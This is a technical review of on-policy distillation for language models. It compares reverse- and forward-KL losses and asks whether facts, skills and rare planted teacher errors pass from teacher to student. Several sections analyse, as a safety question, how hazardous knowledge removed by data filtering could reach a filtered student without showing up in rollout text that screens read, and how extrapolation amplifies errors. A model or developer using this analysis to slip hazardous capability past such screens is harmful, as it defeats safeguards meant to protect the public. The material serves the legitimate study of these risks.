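The formulas so far compare the two models on every token in the vocabulary. Many developers compare fewer tokens, because storing the full comparison takes a lot of memory. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe three versions of reverse-KL training, which compare the models on the sampled token, the top k tokens or the full vocabulary.

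*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways an update can move a token's logit. A token gets direct feedback if the software looks up the teacher's probability for it. All other tokens can move only indirectly, because softmax probabilities must add up to one. The size of an indirect change depends on the student's probability for that token, not the teacher's.

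**Sampled-token scoring** uses only the token that the student wrote. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, work out the update exactly. If r is the per-token score of the written token y, training moves the logits in proportion to

Written token: r · (1 − p(y))

Any other token v: −r · p(v)

When the student writes A, which happens 70% of the time, the score is −0.56. A's logit falls by 0.17, and D's rises by less than 0.0001. When the student writes D, which happens once in 10,000 visits to the prefix, the score is +8.29 and D's logit rises by about 8.3. Averaged over all four tokens, D's logit rises by 0.0009, the same as in the table. At a fixed prefix, sampled-token scoring therefore gives the right update on average (it is unbiased), but the updates vary widely from one rollout to the next.

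Shao and colleagues find that individual updates tend to be larger when the student writes an unlikely token. The average update for such a token is still small, because it is weighted by the student's low probability of writing it. In the paper's mathematics runs, the 10% of tokens on which the student and teacher disagreed most accounted for 74.6% of the total size of the gradients.

Some developers limit the scores to keep these rare, large updates from disrupting training, and Shao and colleagues cite Kimi K3 as an example. The limit biases the estimate. In the four-token example, capping scores at 2 would reduce the average push on D by about 70%.

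**Top-k scoring** uses several tokens at each position, usually the k tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. With k = 3, D gets no direct feedback. The version that Li, Zuo and colleagues use rescales each model's probabilities for the three remaining tokens so that they add up to one. This removes the teacher's 0.40 on D from the calculation, and D's logit doesn't change. The measured divergence drops from 0.585 to 0.075, so the two models would appear to nearly agree in a training log.

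Luo and colleagues' version keeps the original probabilities and leaves the other tokens out of the sum. D's logit then rises indirectly, by about 0.00016, which is less than a fifth of the correct amount. Top-k scoring is biased in both versions. The bias matters most for words to which the student gives low probability, although a word can later receive direct feedback if other updates lift it into the student's top k.

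Choosing the top k from the teacher's probabilities has the opposite effect. For instance, Micius-Flash uses forward KL on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. D would be among them even if the student had never written it.

**Full-vocabulary scoring** gives the student direct feedback on every token in the vocabulary at every prefix it reaches. For the Qwen3 models in *ErrOPD*, that is 151,936 tokens per position. The calculation is exact at each prefix, so it has no bias there and no noise from the choice of token.

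| Scoring | Tokens with direct feedback | Gradient at a fixed prefix | Push on D's logit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token, reverse KL | The token the student wrote | Unbiased but noisy | 8.3 when the student writes D, otherwise less than 0.0001 |
| Student's top 3, reverse KL | The student's three likeliest tokens | Biased | None or 0.00016, depending on the version |
| Full vocabulary, reverse KL | Every token | Exact | 0.0009 at every visit |
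| Full vocabulary, forward KL | Every token | Exact | 0.40 at every visit |

"Unbiased" and "exact" here refer to the divergence at one position. Like GKD, these methods don't account for how an update changes the prefixes the student will reach next, so none of them gives the full gradient for whole responses.

Sampled-token scoring takes the least compute and, for mathematics, seems to lose little. Li, Zuo and colleagues compared it with top-k scoring, for k from 1 to 64, on a 1.5-billion-parameter student and found that it did about as well. Only k = 1 was clearly worse, and raising k above 4 brought almost no further improvement. The tokens that appeared in both the teacher's and the student's top 16 held 97% to 99% of the probability, and training on those shared tokens alone worked nearly as well as training on the student's whole top 16.

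The result suggests that successful distillation in mathematics mostly reweights words that are already likely under both models. It doesn't show that the remaining 1% to 3% is harmless. For a filtered student, the start of a hazardous technique's name would fall in that remainder.

### What a reader of the rollouts can see

Sampled-token scoring gives direct feedback on every word the student wrote and on no others, so a reader can see every word that was scored, but not the scores. If a screen removed every rollout in which the student wrote D at this prefix, it would remove about 93% of the average push on D's logit there.

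Full-vocabulary reverse KL has the same average gradient as the other method, but it pushes on D a little at every visit, including those where the student writes A. A text screen that removes the rare rollouts containing D would therefore make almost no difference, although it can interrupt the push under the other method.

With forward KL, each visit also pushes D's logit up by 0.40. A reader who sees only "A" can't tell that the update was largely about D. This doesn't require the full vocabulary. In its forward-KL runs, *ErrOPD* draws one token from the teacher at each position and trains the student towards it, but that token never enters the rollout.

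Even forward KL has a limit, because the teacher scores only the prefixes that the student reaches. Strauss and colleagues' formulas multiply every gradient by the probability that the student reaches the prefix, whichever divergence is used. If the name of a hazardous technique takes three tokens, the teacher's scores can initially teach the student only the first. The student has to write the first token before the teacher can score the second, and the second before the teacher can score the third.

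A student learning a long name this way will therefore begin to write parts of it in its rollouts, where a screen might find them. A hazard that depends on a single token, such as "yes" in place of "no", has no parts that a screen could catch early.

### How an update at one prefix affects others

The analysis so far assumes that training can set the logits at each prefix separately, but a real model computes them all from the same weights. The weight update multiplies each logit's gradient by that logit's sensitivity to each weight, then sums the results over all the prefixes in the batch. This update changes the logits at every prefix, including those that no rollout contained.

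Models generalise this way. Thinking Machines' student did so from one calculus problem, and Hinton and colleagues' classifier did so from images of other digits.

It also means that a token can become more likely even when its own score doesn't push it up. If a batch has a thousand prefixes where the student often makes a related choice, and only one where the hazardous token belongs, the updates from the thousand can outweigh the update from that one. *ErrOPD* includes a case in which training on a frequent decision also made a rare error more likely.

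The student-probability factor is a poor guide to how fast the odds of an error change. Li, Jiang and colleagues measured these changes at prefixes outside the training data and found that they didn't scale with the student's own probability there, although the two-option formula predicts that they would. The optimizer contributes to the mismatch. Most developers use Adam or a close relative, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, so a small gradient doesn't always lead to a small step. Li, Jiang and colleagues use the formula to predict which way the odds move and where they settle, but not how quickly.

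When the teacher scores only sampled tokens, its direct feedback is limited to words the student wrote, which a text screen can read. But the student uses the same weights for every prompt, so this feedback can still change its behavior on prompts and topics that don't appear in the screened text.

### When a refusing teacher scores a compliant answer

In a safety-minded recipe, the teacher has usually learned to refuse harmful requests. The student may not have, so the teacher may have to score a rollout that contains no refusal. If the student opens with "Sure" with a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.02, the per-token score is about −3.4, and training makes the opening less likely.

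The teacher's scores for later words are harder to predict, because the prefix already contains the start of a compliant answer. The teacher may still put most of its probability on breaking off, or it may continue the answer, in which case the student's next words would score close to zero.

The closest evidence comes from Piskorz and colleagues, who instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into a student that answered in English. The student mostly kept to English when trained on its own text with reverse KL, but switched almost completely to Spanish when trained with forward KL or on text the teacher wrote. The researchers hypothesize that, despite its instructions, the teacher still assigns high probability to an English continuation after an English prefix. A student trained with reverse KL can then match the teacher without using Spanish.

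If refusal works the same way, the teacher's low scores would be concentrated in the first few words, much as they were at the start of the wrong reasoning in Thinking Machines' ice-cube example. Teachers also become less able to correct a response as it gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues had a teacher take over long mathematics answers that a student had started. The teacher's accuracy advantage over the student was 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points when it took over after 16,000.

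Refusals may still pass to the student overall, since every response has an opening. Strauss and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful. When the loss compared the models one token at a time, the student's refusal rates moved towards the teacher's under forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The student refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

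A loss over whole responses, like MiniLLM's, had a different effect. The student came to refuse nearly all the harmless requests, although the teacher refused only 17.5% of them. The paper traces this to the credit that a token receives for what comes after it. In effect, the student trains towards an altered teacher, whose probability for token v is proportional to

q(v) · exp(−K(v))

where K(v) is the reverse KL over the rest of the response once the student has written v. Suppose the teacher gives a helpful opening 0.80 and a refusal 0.20, and that K is 5 after the helpful opening and 1 after the refusal. The altered teacher gives the refusal a probability of about 0.93. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models have little left to disagree about after one begins.

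None of these experiments recorded the scores a refusing teacher gives partway through a compliant answer. Those scores matter for a filtered student because a teacher can refuse a request and still have the knowledge needed to answer it. If the teacher favors continuing the compliant answer, its probabilities for the next word could contain information it would have refused to write. Under forward KL, that information would directly affect the student's update.

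## Whether facts and skills the student lacks get through

The gradient formulas suggest that reverse KL is slow to teach a student anything it almost never writes, but they don't show how much this matters for facts and skills in practice. Tang and Yang (2026) measured this in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. They invented the facts, so they knew exactly what the student lacked.

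### A test with invented facts

Each fact was a table of 100 entries that gives a random digit for every pair of digits. To apply a table to two four-digit numbers, a model looks up the two first digits, then the two second digits, and so on. One table turns 1234 and 5678 into 9025. The entries follow no rule, so a model can answer reliably only if it has learned them. The students learned 20 of the 25 tables before distillation and never saw the other five.

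The skill was combining results in the right order. In a chain, such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, each step uses the previous step's result. In a branching tree, such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the model has to keep the first result while it works out the second. The students could solve chains but almost no trees. All the multi-step problems had seven operations, and the models wrote out every step before the answer.

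Tang and Yang used four models from three families, with 0.6 billion to 7 billion parameters. From each initial student they trained three teachers. One learned the five missing tables, one learned to solve trees, and one learned both. An unchanged copy of the student served as a control teacher. They then distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the student, using full-vocabulary reverse KL and three passes over 20,000 prompts. These are the averages for students whose teacher had the relevant facts or skill:

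| Test | Likeliest answer correct | At least one of 32 sampled answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trees of unseen shapes, using known tables | 79.10% | 88.11% |
| One operation with a missing table | 13.12% | 15.74% |
| Chains using only missing tables | 0.54% | 2.58% |

With the control teacher, students solved 0.72% of the unseen trees and 0.03% of the single operations. The trees in the distillation prompts came in 64 shapes, and the unseen test used 128 other shapes that neither teacher nor student had trained on. The students had therefore learned a general way of working through trees.

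Scores on facts varied widely between models. Gemma-2-2B got 32.95% of the single operations right, while the other three models averaged about 6.5%. Even these low scores probably understate how much the students learned, because all four digits have to be right. A student that knew half of the entries in each missing table would get only about 6% of the answers right. In one of the paper's examples, a student wrote 0135 where the correct result was 8135. The students may have learned a good part of the missing tables, though not enough to use them reliably. They also had many chances to learn them, since by a rough count from the paper's settings, a student reached each missing entry more than 1,000 times on average.

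### The loss decides whether facts pass

On-policy distillation usually combines student-written text with reverse KL, and either could have kept the student from learning the facts. Tang and Yang therefore tried all four combinations of text and loss on two of the models.

How well the students learned missing facts depended almost entirely on the loss. When they trained on their own text, switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on single operations from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. Forward KL on the teacher's text gave almost the same accuracy, 54.05% and 93.00%. The students therefore learned the facts about as well from the teacher's scores on the students' own text, which was wrong at first, as from text that contained the right answers.

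Whose text was used also affected how well the student learned a skill. Tang and Yang measured how many bits it takes to encode a correct worked solution using the student's predictions. A lower number means the student assigns the solution a higher probability. For Qwen3-4B trained with reverse KL, the number was 2.40 bits with the teacher's text and 1.77 with the student's. With forward KL, it was 2.13 and 1.15. Gemma-2-2B also did better with its own text under both losses, and the share of correct answers was higher with the student's text in three of the four comparisons.

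They then tried several compromises between the two losses, with Qwen3-4B writing its own text:

| Loss | Missing facts | Unseen trees |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, equally weighted | 9.1% | 70.6% |
| EOPD: reverse KL, plus forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 13.7% | 78.7% |
| ToDi: a mix of both, set separately for each token | 64.3% | 86.4% |

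The Jensen-Shannon result fits Strauss and colleagues' finding that this divergence keeps the student-probability factor. EOPD probably does little for facts because a teacher that has learned a fact predicts it with high confidence, and the forward-KL term that EOPD adds rarely applies there. ToDi did best on both tests, so a developer could adopt it to improve reasoning and pass on more facts as a side effect.

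### How well the student-probability factor explains it

Tang and Yang attribute the poor transfer of facts to the student-probability factor, because a student that lacks a fact assigns almost no probability to the right answer.

This is probably right in general, but digits are a poor test of it. A student that guesses evenly among ten digits gives the right one a probability of 0.1. If the teacher puts 0.991 on that digit and 0.001 on each of the others, the reverse-KL gradient is −0.62 and the forward-KL gradient is −0.89. The reverse-KL gradient would be much smaller than the forward-KL gradient only where the student was confident in a wrong digit. Yet the paper reports that, during training, the two models still disagreed most where the student spread its probability over digits it couldn't tell apart.

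*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it varied how unlikely the right token was. The teacher read a document that listed 64 keys, each with a random code. The student was the same 1.7-billion-parameter model without the document, and had to learn the codes from the teacher's scores. The codes used between 2 and 62 different symbols, and the more symbols there were, the less likely the right one was at the start. At a fixed code length, reverse KL did worse as the number of symbols grew, while forward KL stayed close to perfect. Whether the text came from the student or the teacher made little difference to the reverse-KL runs.

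Code length is another limit, because a student training on its own text can learn a string of unfamiliar tokens only from front to back. When the student trained with forward KL on its own text, its recall collapsed once codes were longer than a few dozen tokens, whereas recall stayed near perfect with forward KL on the teacher's text. Forward KL on the student's own text can therefore teach a short fact, but may fail to teach a long, unpredictable one.

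### Why skill gets through under the same loss

The trees were easier to learn than the tables, even though the initial Qwen3-4B student solved only 1.45% of trees with the shapes that the distillation prompts used, in 32 attempts per problem.

The likely explanation is that a complete solution can be rare even when none of its steps is. A student that gave each of seven correct steps a probability of 0.5 would solve less than 1% of the problems. Reverse KL works well on choices like these. In Tang and Yang's example of a failed tree, the student took the next number in the prompt when it should first have worked out the branch that began with that number. Both options were readily available to the student. With a missing table, the student can't work out the right digit from the prompt or from what it already knows. Tang and Yang don't report the probabilities of individual steps, so this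 remains an interpretation.

Measurements on mathematics problems also support this. In *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) saved prefixes that students had written and checked how much closer each student came to its teacher at those positions after training. They distinguished disagreements in which the teacher favoured one of the student's most likely tokens from those in which it favoured some other token. The first kind predicted about twice as much improvement as the second, with coefficients of about 0.087 and 0.044.

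The second coefficient is smaller but positive, so the student does learn something from tokens outside its usual choices. Wang and colleagues propose training only on the positions with the most learnable disagreement. In their tests, training on 5% of positions often worked better than training on all of them. A developer who used this method to improve training would probably also drop many of the positions where the student could learn an unfamiliar fact.

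### Recent facts and competition mathematics

Tang and Yang repeated the comparison with real questions. They collected 809 question-answer pairs about facts that became public in 2026, too late to be in the training data of their student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For mathematics, they used competition problems, 799 for distillation and 201 for testing. The loss was reverse KL.

| Model | Recent facts | Competition mathematics |
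|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 11.25% | 17.41% |
| Fact teacher | 84.55% | 13.93% |
| Student of the fact teacher | 9.64% | 19.40% |
| Mathematics teacher | 12.24% | 43.78% |
| Student of the mathematics teacher | 10.75% | 23.88% |

The fact teacher's student practised on the test questions themselves, but its score gives no sign that it learned any of the answers. The result for mathematics is weaker than the one for trees. The mathematics teacher's student solved 13 more problems out of 201, closing about a quarter of the gap to its teacher's score. The fact teacher's student also solved four more, although its teacher was worse at mathematics than the student had been, so a difference of a few problems may be chance. Each condition had only one run, and Tang and Yang report no forward-KL run on the recent facts.

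### Experiments in which students did learn facts

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, report much better factual learning from on-policy distillation. They used one 7-billion-parameter model as both teacher and student. The teacher received each question with a Wikipedia article about a 2025 natural disaster and a worked answer, while the student received only the question. After training, the student answered 89% of the questions completely correctly, up from 0%. Training directly on the written answers gave 80%, and continued pretraining on the articles gave 9%. The distilled student also answered 98% of indirect questions correctly, such as which countries needed international aid that year, compared with 80% for the student trained on the written answers.

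The loss may explain much of the difference from Tang and Yang's result. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from reverse KL but say that forward KL worked best in practice. If they also used forward KL in the factual runs, their result is consistent with Tang and Yang's. The teacher's prompt also mattered, since the student's score fell from 89% to 75% when the teacher received the article without the worked answer.

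Their students were given no text, but sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." because the teacher had one. The researchers mostly removed this habit by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, which would also remove a clue for anyone reading the rollouts.

The loss can't be the full explanation, because Cho and colleagues also found some factual learning under reverse KL. They trained 8-billion-parameter students on questions about one scientific article at a time, with a teacher that could read the article. On a test that scores word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1, ordinary on-policy distillation raised a Llama student from 0.148 to 0.390. The untrained model scored 0.764 with the article in its prompt. On biomedical questions with a single correct term, the share of exactly correct first answers rose from 12.1% to 31.7%.

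These students had more opportunity to learn each fact than the students in the test of recent facts. Cho and colleagues trained for ten epochs on between about 600 and 1,300 questions per article, so many questions probably touched on the same facts, whereas Tang and Yang's 809 pairs covered many unrelated subjects. Cho and colleagues' reverse-KL students also kept improving as training went from 5 epochs to 10 and then 15. Cho and colleagues regard reverse KL's weakness as slow learning within a fixed budget, and don't claim that it could never teach the facts. Together with the partly learned tables, this suggests that a student trained with reverse KL learns more facts as it meets them more often.

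### Whether distillation adds abilities or draws them out

Researchers also disagree about whether on-policy distillation gives a student new reasoning ability or makes it better at using the ability it already has. A common measure is Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only made the student more reliable at solutions it already found often, its Pass@k at large k would hardly change.

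The Qwen3 developers found that on-policy distillation raised Pass@64 on AIME problems, whereas reinforcement learning from the same starting point did not. This is weak evidence that the student gained new abilities, because Pass@64 can also rise when a student gets better at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. For example, if the chance of success on one attempt rises from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 27% to 96%. Each year's AIME also has only 30 problems, so solving one more moves the score by more than three percentage points.

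However, Tang and Yang cite studies in which the student from before distillation matched or overtook the distilled one when both had more attempts. They also cite Ding and Zhang, who matched the reasoning gains without a teacher by suppressing the student's own unlikely tokens.

Li, Zuo and colleagues argue, however, that distillation works only if the teacher can provide something new to the student. They distilled each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. One teacher came from the same training process as the student, and the other had received further reinforcement learning in mathematics. The second teacher produced much larger gains and closed more of the gap between student and teacher.

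In another experiment, they took a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had already improved, and used its checkpoint from before that training as the teacher. The student lost almost all of its gains. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family had the same effect, although it scored slightly higher than the student. The larger model presumably stores more facts, but these evidently did not improve the student's mathematics.

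The researchers mean different things by "new knowledge", so these findings conflict less than they seem to. Li, Zuo and colleagues use it to mean mathematical ability gained through further training. In their experiments, tokens already likely under both models accounted for nearly all of the benefit, which fits the account of trees as a series of familiar choices. A student can gain an ability it lacked by making likely steps in a better order. The trees are better evidence of this than Pass@64, because more attempts barely helped the student before distillation. None of this shows that a student can learn an isolated fact the same way.

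### A method that lets facts through

Cho and colleagues changed on-policy distillation so that facts would pass more easily. At each position, their method, Adaptive-Policy Distillation, measures the forward KL between teacher and student, κ, and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

g = 1 − exp(−κ/τ)

The setting τ controls how large a disagreement has to be before the method responds strongly. The number g then has two uses:

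sampling probability = (1 − g) · S(v) + g · T(v)

loss = (1 − g) · reverse KL + g · forward KL

Where the teacher and student agree, g is close to 0 and training is ordinary on-policy distillation. Where the teacher has information the student lacks, g rises, so the next token is more likely to come from the teacher and the loss moves towards forward KL. Both changes fade as the student learns.

On the test of word overlap, the method raised the Llama student's score to 0.558, compared with 0.390 for ordinary on-policy distillation and 0.485 for training on the teacher's answers. Cho and colleagues also varied the text and the loss separately on the biomedical questions. This table gives the Llama student's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the right answer near the top:

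| Source of the text | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.324 | 0.450 | 0.472 |
| Adaptive mixture | 0.309 | 0.479 | 0.486 |
| Teacher | 0.310 | 0.464 | 0.481 |

Teacher-written text didn't help under reverse KL. When the student wrote all the text, the adaptive loss still achieved about nine-tenths of the full method's improvement, so most of the extra learning doesn't require any teacher tokens in the rollout.

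The full method would make a hazardous fact easier to catch. If the filtered student gives the name of a technique a probability of 0.0001, the teacher gives it 0.90, and everything else is treated as one alternative, κ is about 8. Even with τ = 10, the highest setting that Cho and colleagues tried, g is about 0.55, so the name would appear in roughly half of the rollouts that reach that position. The adaptive loss on student text would push the student towards the name just as strongly, but the name would at first almost never appear.

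### What a filtered student would probably learn

A brief literature search found no experiment that distilled an unfiltered teacher into a filtered student on-policy and then tested for the removed knowledge. The closest cases used different pairings of teacher and student. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developer filtered harmful content from the pretraining data and later used multi-teacher on-policy distillation, but the developer trained the safety teacher from the same filtered checkpoint, and the filtering mainly targeted sexual content and personal information. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reverses the roles, with a teacher whose pretraining was designed for safety and a student with ordinary pretraining. On-policy distillation passed on the teacher's resistance to attacks better than off-policy distillation did, but this is little evidence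 about whether hazardous facts can pass from an unfiltered teacher to a filtered student.

Conclusions about filtered students must therefore be inferred from students that lacked invented, recent or document-specific facts. On that evidence, an isolated hazardous fact, such as a name or quantity that the student almost never writes, should transfer poorly under pure reverse KL. A procedure that needs several such facts should transfer even less well, since the students that learned some of the missing tables could rarely complete a chain of them.

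Short facts should transfer much better under forward KL, and the first updates could teach them from rollouts that don't contain them. The same is probably true of losses that include the teacher's most likely tokens, such as the one in Micius-Flash. In recipes that start with an off-policy stage, forward KL on the teacher's text could teach facts before on-policy training begins, but those facts would be in the text, where a screen could find them.

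Poor transfer under reverse KL does not guarantee safety. A filter may leave traces of a subject behind, so the right word starts with a low but not negligible probability, and longer training gives that probability more chances to rise. On the other hand, these experiments prompted the student for the missing facts. If a developer distils only on mathematics and code, the student would seldom reach a prefix where a hazardous fact comes next, so much less hazardous knowledge should transfer.

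Skill at combining known facts should transfer well to the student under either loss, and filtering gives less protection against it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use a scientific abstract in the prompt to answer questions on the removed subject. If distillation made such a model better at multi-step reasoning, it might also make better use of a hazardous user-supplied document. A screen would have little to remove, because the practice problems could all be harmless. Tang and Yang's students learned to solve trees with shapes that never appeared in their training prompts. Nobody appears to have tested whether reasoning learned from mathematics carries over to a filtered subject such as virology. The modest gain on competition problems suggests the effect could be much smaller than it was for trees.

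## When rare teacher behaviour gets through

A student may be able to do something but almost never do it. For example, any language model can end a list too early, but a well-trained one rarely does. If the student's teacher does so often, distillation may pass the habit on. Reverse KL should pass it on slowly, for the same reason it is slow to teach a missing fact. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *ErrOPD* by planting errors in teachers, so they knew exactly what the errors were and how often each teacher made them.

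### A list that ends one item early

The models received eight items, either products from a shopping search or customer reviews, and had to return a structured list with a score for each. The researchers fine-tuned every model on this task, but shortened about a fifth of the teachers' training lists to seven items. The teachers then ended the list early in 19% to 22% of their samples. The students did so at most once in about 800 samples.

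The error depends on one token, because after the seventh item the model either closes the list or goes on to the eighth. Each student then trained on its own text for 42 steps of 128 prompts. The reverse-KL and forward-KL runs had the same starting student, teacher, prompts and learning rate. The table gives the rise in the student's error rate, in percentage points:

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's error rate | Rise under reverse KL | Rise under forward KL |
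|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 4B | 19.4% | Under 0.05 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | Qwen3.5, 9B | 22.0% | Under 0.05 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | Qwen3.5, 9B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | Qwen3.5, 9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | Olmo 3.1, 32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 |

The reverse-KL students did learn other things. For Qwen3, their divergence from the teacher fell by about 9% over all other tokens, but by less than 1% at the choice after the seventh item. Forward KL reduced the divergence at that choice by 72% to 80%. With a worse teacher, which ended 78% of its lists early, the forward-KL student ended 63% early, while the reverse-KL students still made no errors in 800 samples per run.

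Other errors gave similar results. One teacher sometimes wrote LIMIT 2 instead of LIMIT 1 in database queries, which leaves a query valid but changes its answer. When every training prompt called for this choice, the forward-KL student made the error in 13.5% of samples, close to the teacher's 12.9%. The reverse-KL student never made it in 1,700 samples.

Forward KL was much less effective at passing on longer errors. Another teacher sometimes replaced an item's ID with a fixed string of ten tokens. The forward-KL student did not use a real ID in 12.3% of samples, but it never wrote the teacher's string. This fits the earlier point that the teacher can't score the later tokens of a string until the student has written the earlier ones.

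### Changing the size of one gradient

Li and colleagues tested the main alternatives to the student-probability factor as possible explanations for the difference between the losses. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text passed on the error in every run after the same 42 steps, so training was long enough. Full-vocabulary reverse KL, which gives every token direct feedback, also passed on almost nothing, so bad luck in sampling wasn't the cause.

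They then changed the gradient at the seventh-item choice and nowhere else. These positions make up about 0.6% of the tokens in the Qwen3 student's rollouts. They account for about 0.1% of the total size of the reverse-KL gradients, compared with 5% to 14% under forward KL. At these positions, the researchers multiplied the whole set of reverse-KL logit gradients by one number, chosen so that their overall size matched forward KL's. The relative push on each token stayed the same. They also ran the opposite test, shrinking forward KL's gradient there to the size of reverse KL's. These are the students' error rates after 42 steps:

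| Full-vocabulary loss | Qwen3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.05% | 0% |
| Reverse KL, enlarged at the seventh-item choice | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Forward KL | 17.1% | 20.5% |
| Forward KL, reduced at the seventh-item choice | 8.8% | 0% |

The size of the gradient at one choice was therefore enough to pass the error to the student under reverse KL. On Llama, it was also necessary under forward KL. On Qwen3, about half the effect remained after reducing that gradient, so updates at other positions must also have pushed the student towards the error.

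The margin of protection was small. Tripling the reverse-KL gradient at that choice brought the Qwen3 student to an error rate of 7.2%. This hardly changed the average size of the whole model's updates, so a developer watching that number would not have noticed the change. A loss of 95% reverse KL and 5% forward KL brought the student's error rate to 9.6%. Developers who add a little forward KL to improve learning, as some of the methods in the previous section do, may lose most of the protection.

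### Longer training

Li and colleagues next trained eight Qwen3 students with sampled-token reverse KL for 210 steps instead of 42. Three of them acquired the error and ended with rates of 17% to 20%, close to the teacher's. The other five never made it more than once in 800 samples. All five students trained with full-vocabulary reverse KL acquired the error by step 84.

The delay also depended on the model family. With the same task and recipe, 2 of 8 Olmo 3 runs and 1 of 24 Llama runs rose to about the teacher's rate within 210 steps. The researchers show that the families differ but don't explain why.

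In five runs at ten times the usual learning rate, the students wrote the error an average of 13 times per run during training, but none of them had it at step 42. This doesn't fit the idea that a run acquires the error when the student happens to write it once or twice, as one might expect from the large updates that Shao and colleagues found for unlikely tokens.

The formula for the drive towards the error doesn't predict the timing either. After the researchers fitted its one free constant on a separate experiment, it predicted that no run would acquire the error within 210 steps. It also predicted a rise of 9.3 points within 42 steps at the higher learning rate, where the first five runs showed a rise of 0.1. Li and colleagues therefore claim that there is a delay, but don't claim a rate at which errors pass.

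At the higher learning rate, the error rate could also rise and then fall during training. One student made the error in half of its test samples at step 28 but was back at its starting rate by step 42. A developer who tested only the final model would have missed the increase.

### Students that already make the error

Reverse KL gave much less protection when the student already made the error occasionally. To find out how often was enough, Li and colleagues fine-tuned students to make it at different low rates, then distilled each for 42 steps with reverse KL:

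| Student | Error rate before distillation | Rise after 42 steps, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.011% | Under 0.05 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.051% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.11% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 1.3% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.087% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 0.33% | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 2.0% | 17.9 |

The change comes between one error in 2,000 samples and one in 900 for Qwen3, and between one in 1,100 and one in 300 for Qwen3.5. These thresholds come from two pairs of models, one kind of error and 42 training steps, so they aren't safe limits for other cases. With longer training, even the student that started at 0.011% sometimes acquired the error.

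An existing habit also led a student to learn a longer error. In a test on database queries, the teacher sometimes added a fixed sentence after the query. One student already added text there in 2.6% of samples. With reverse KL, that rose to 8.8%, and nearly all of those samples contained the teacher's exact sentence. A student that had hardly ever added text after the query didn't learn to do so.

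A student can pick up such a habit from very few examples. The Qwen3 student with a rate of 0.11% got it from 25 shortened lists in its fine-tuning data. If a recipe begins with an off-policy stage on the teacher's text, a filter could remove most examples of an unwanted behaviour from that text, and the few it missed might still be enough for the on-policy stage to build on. Li and colleagues did not test such a recipe.

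Distillation can also reinforce the student's own mistakes when most of the text the teacher scores is already wrong. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation did not reliably improve students that trained only on problems they were currently failing. A developer who distils mainly on a student's weak points should therefore check the student's existing errors as well as the teacher's.

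### Errors that come with a frequent decision

Under reverse KL, a student can pick up a rare teacher error that it had no earlier habit of making, if the error is closely related to a choice the student makes often. Li and colleagues built such a case with a Qwen3 student that often wrote too many list items but never too few. Its teacher usually ended lists correctly after the eighth item but occasionally ended them early. Training with reverse KL quickly stopped the student from writing extra items, but within 42 steps the student was also ending 9% of its lists after the seventh item.

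When the teacher never ended lists early, the student stopped writing extra items just as completely and didn't pick up the new error. A likely explanation is that learning to close the list after the eighth item also made the student more likely to close it after the seventh, because the same weights control both choices. The clean teacher's scores would reduce that side effect, while the faulty teacher's scores would allow it up to the teacher's own rate.

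A developer could easily overlook a link like this. The starting student never made the error, so measuring its error rate would have given no warning. The error came with the behaviour that the developer meant to correct.

### How reward extrapolation amplifies errors

The method in *Learning beyond Teacher*, known as ExOPD, aims to make the student outperform its teacher by reward extrapolation, which pushes the student further in the direction in which the teacher differs from a reference model. In Li and colleagues' version, the reference is the student before distillation. If T, S and B are the probabilities that the teacher, the current student and the starting student give to a token, the score becomes

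(log T − log S) + (λ − 1) · (log T − log B)

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary per-token score. At higher values, the training target goes beyond the teacher. For example, if the teacher makes an error with probability 0.2 and the starting student with probability 0.01, the student's target error probability at λ = 1.4 is about 0.47.

Extrapolation amplified the errors that got through. The Qwen3 student's error rate, which began at 1.3%, rose by 19.8 points at λ = 1 and by 48.1 points at λ = 1.4. For the student that learned to end lists early while correcting its extra items, the increase grew from 9.0 points to 94.6, so that student ended almost every list too soon.

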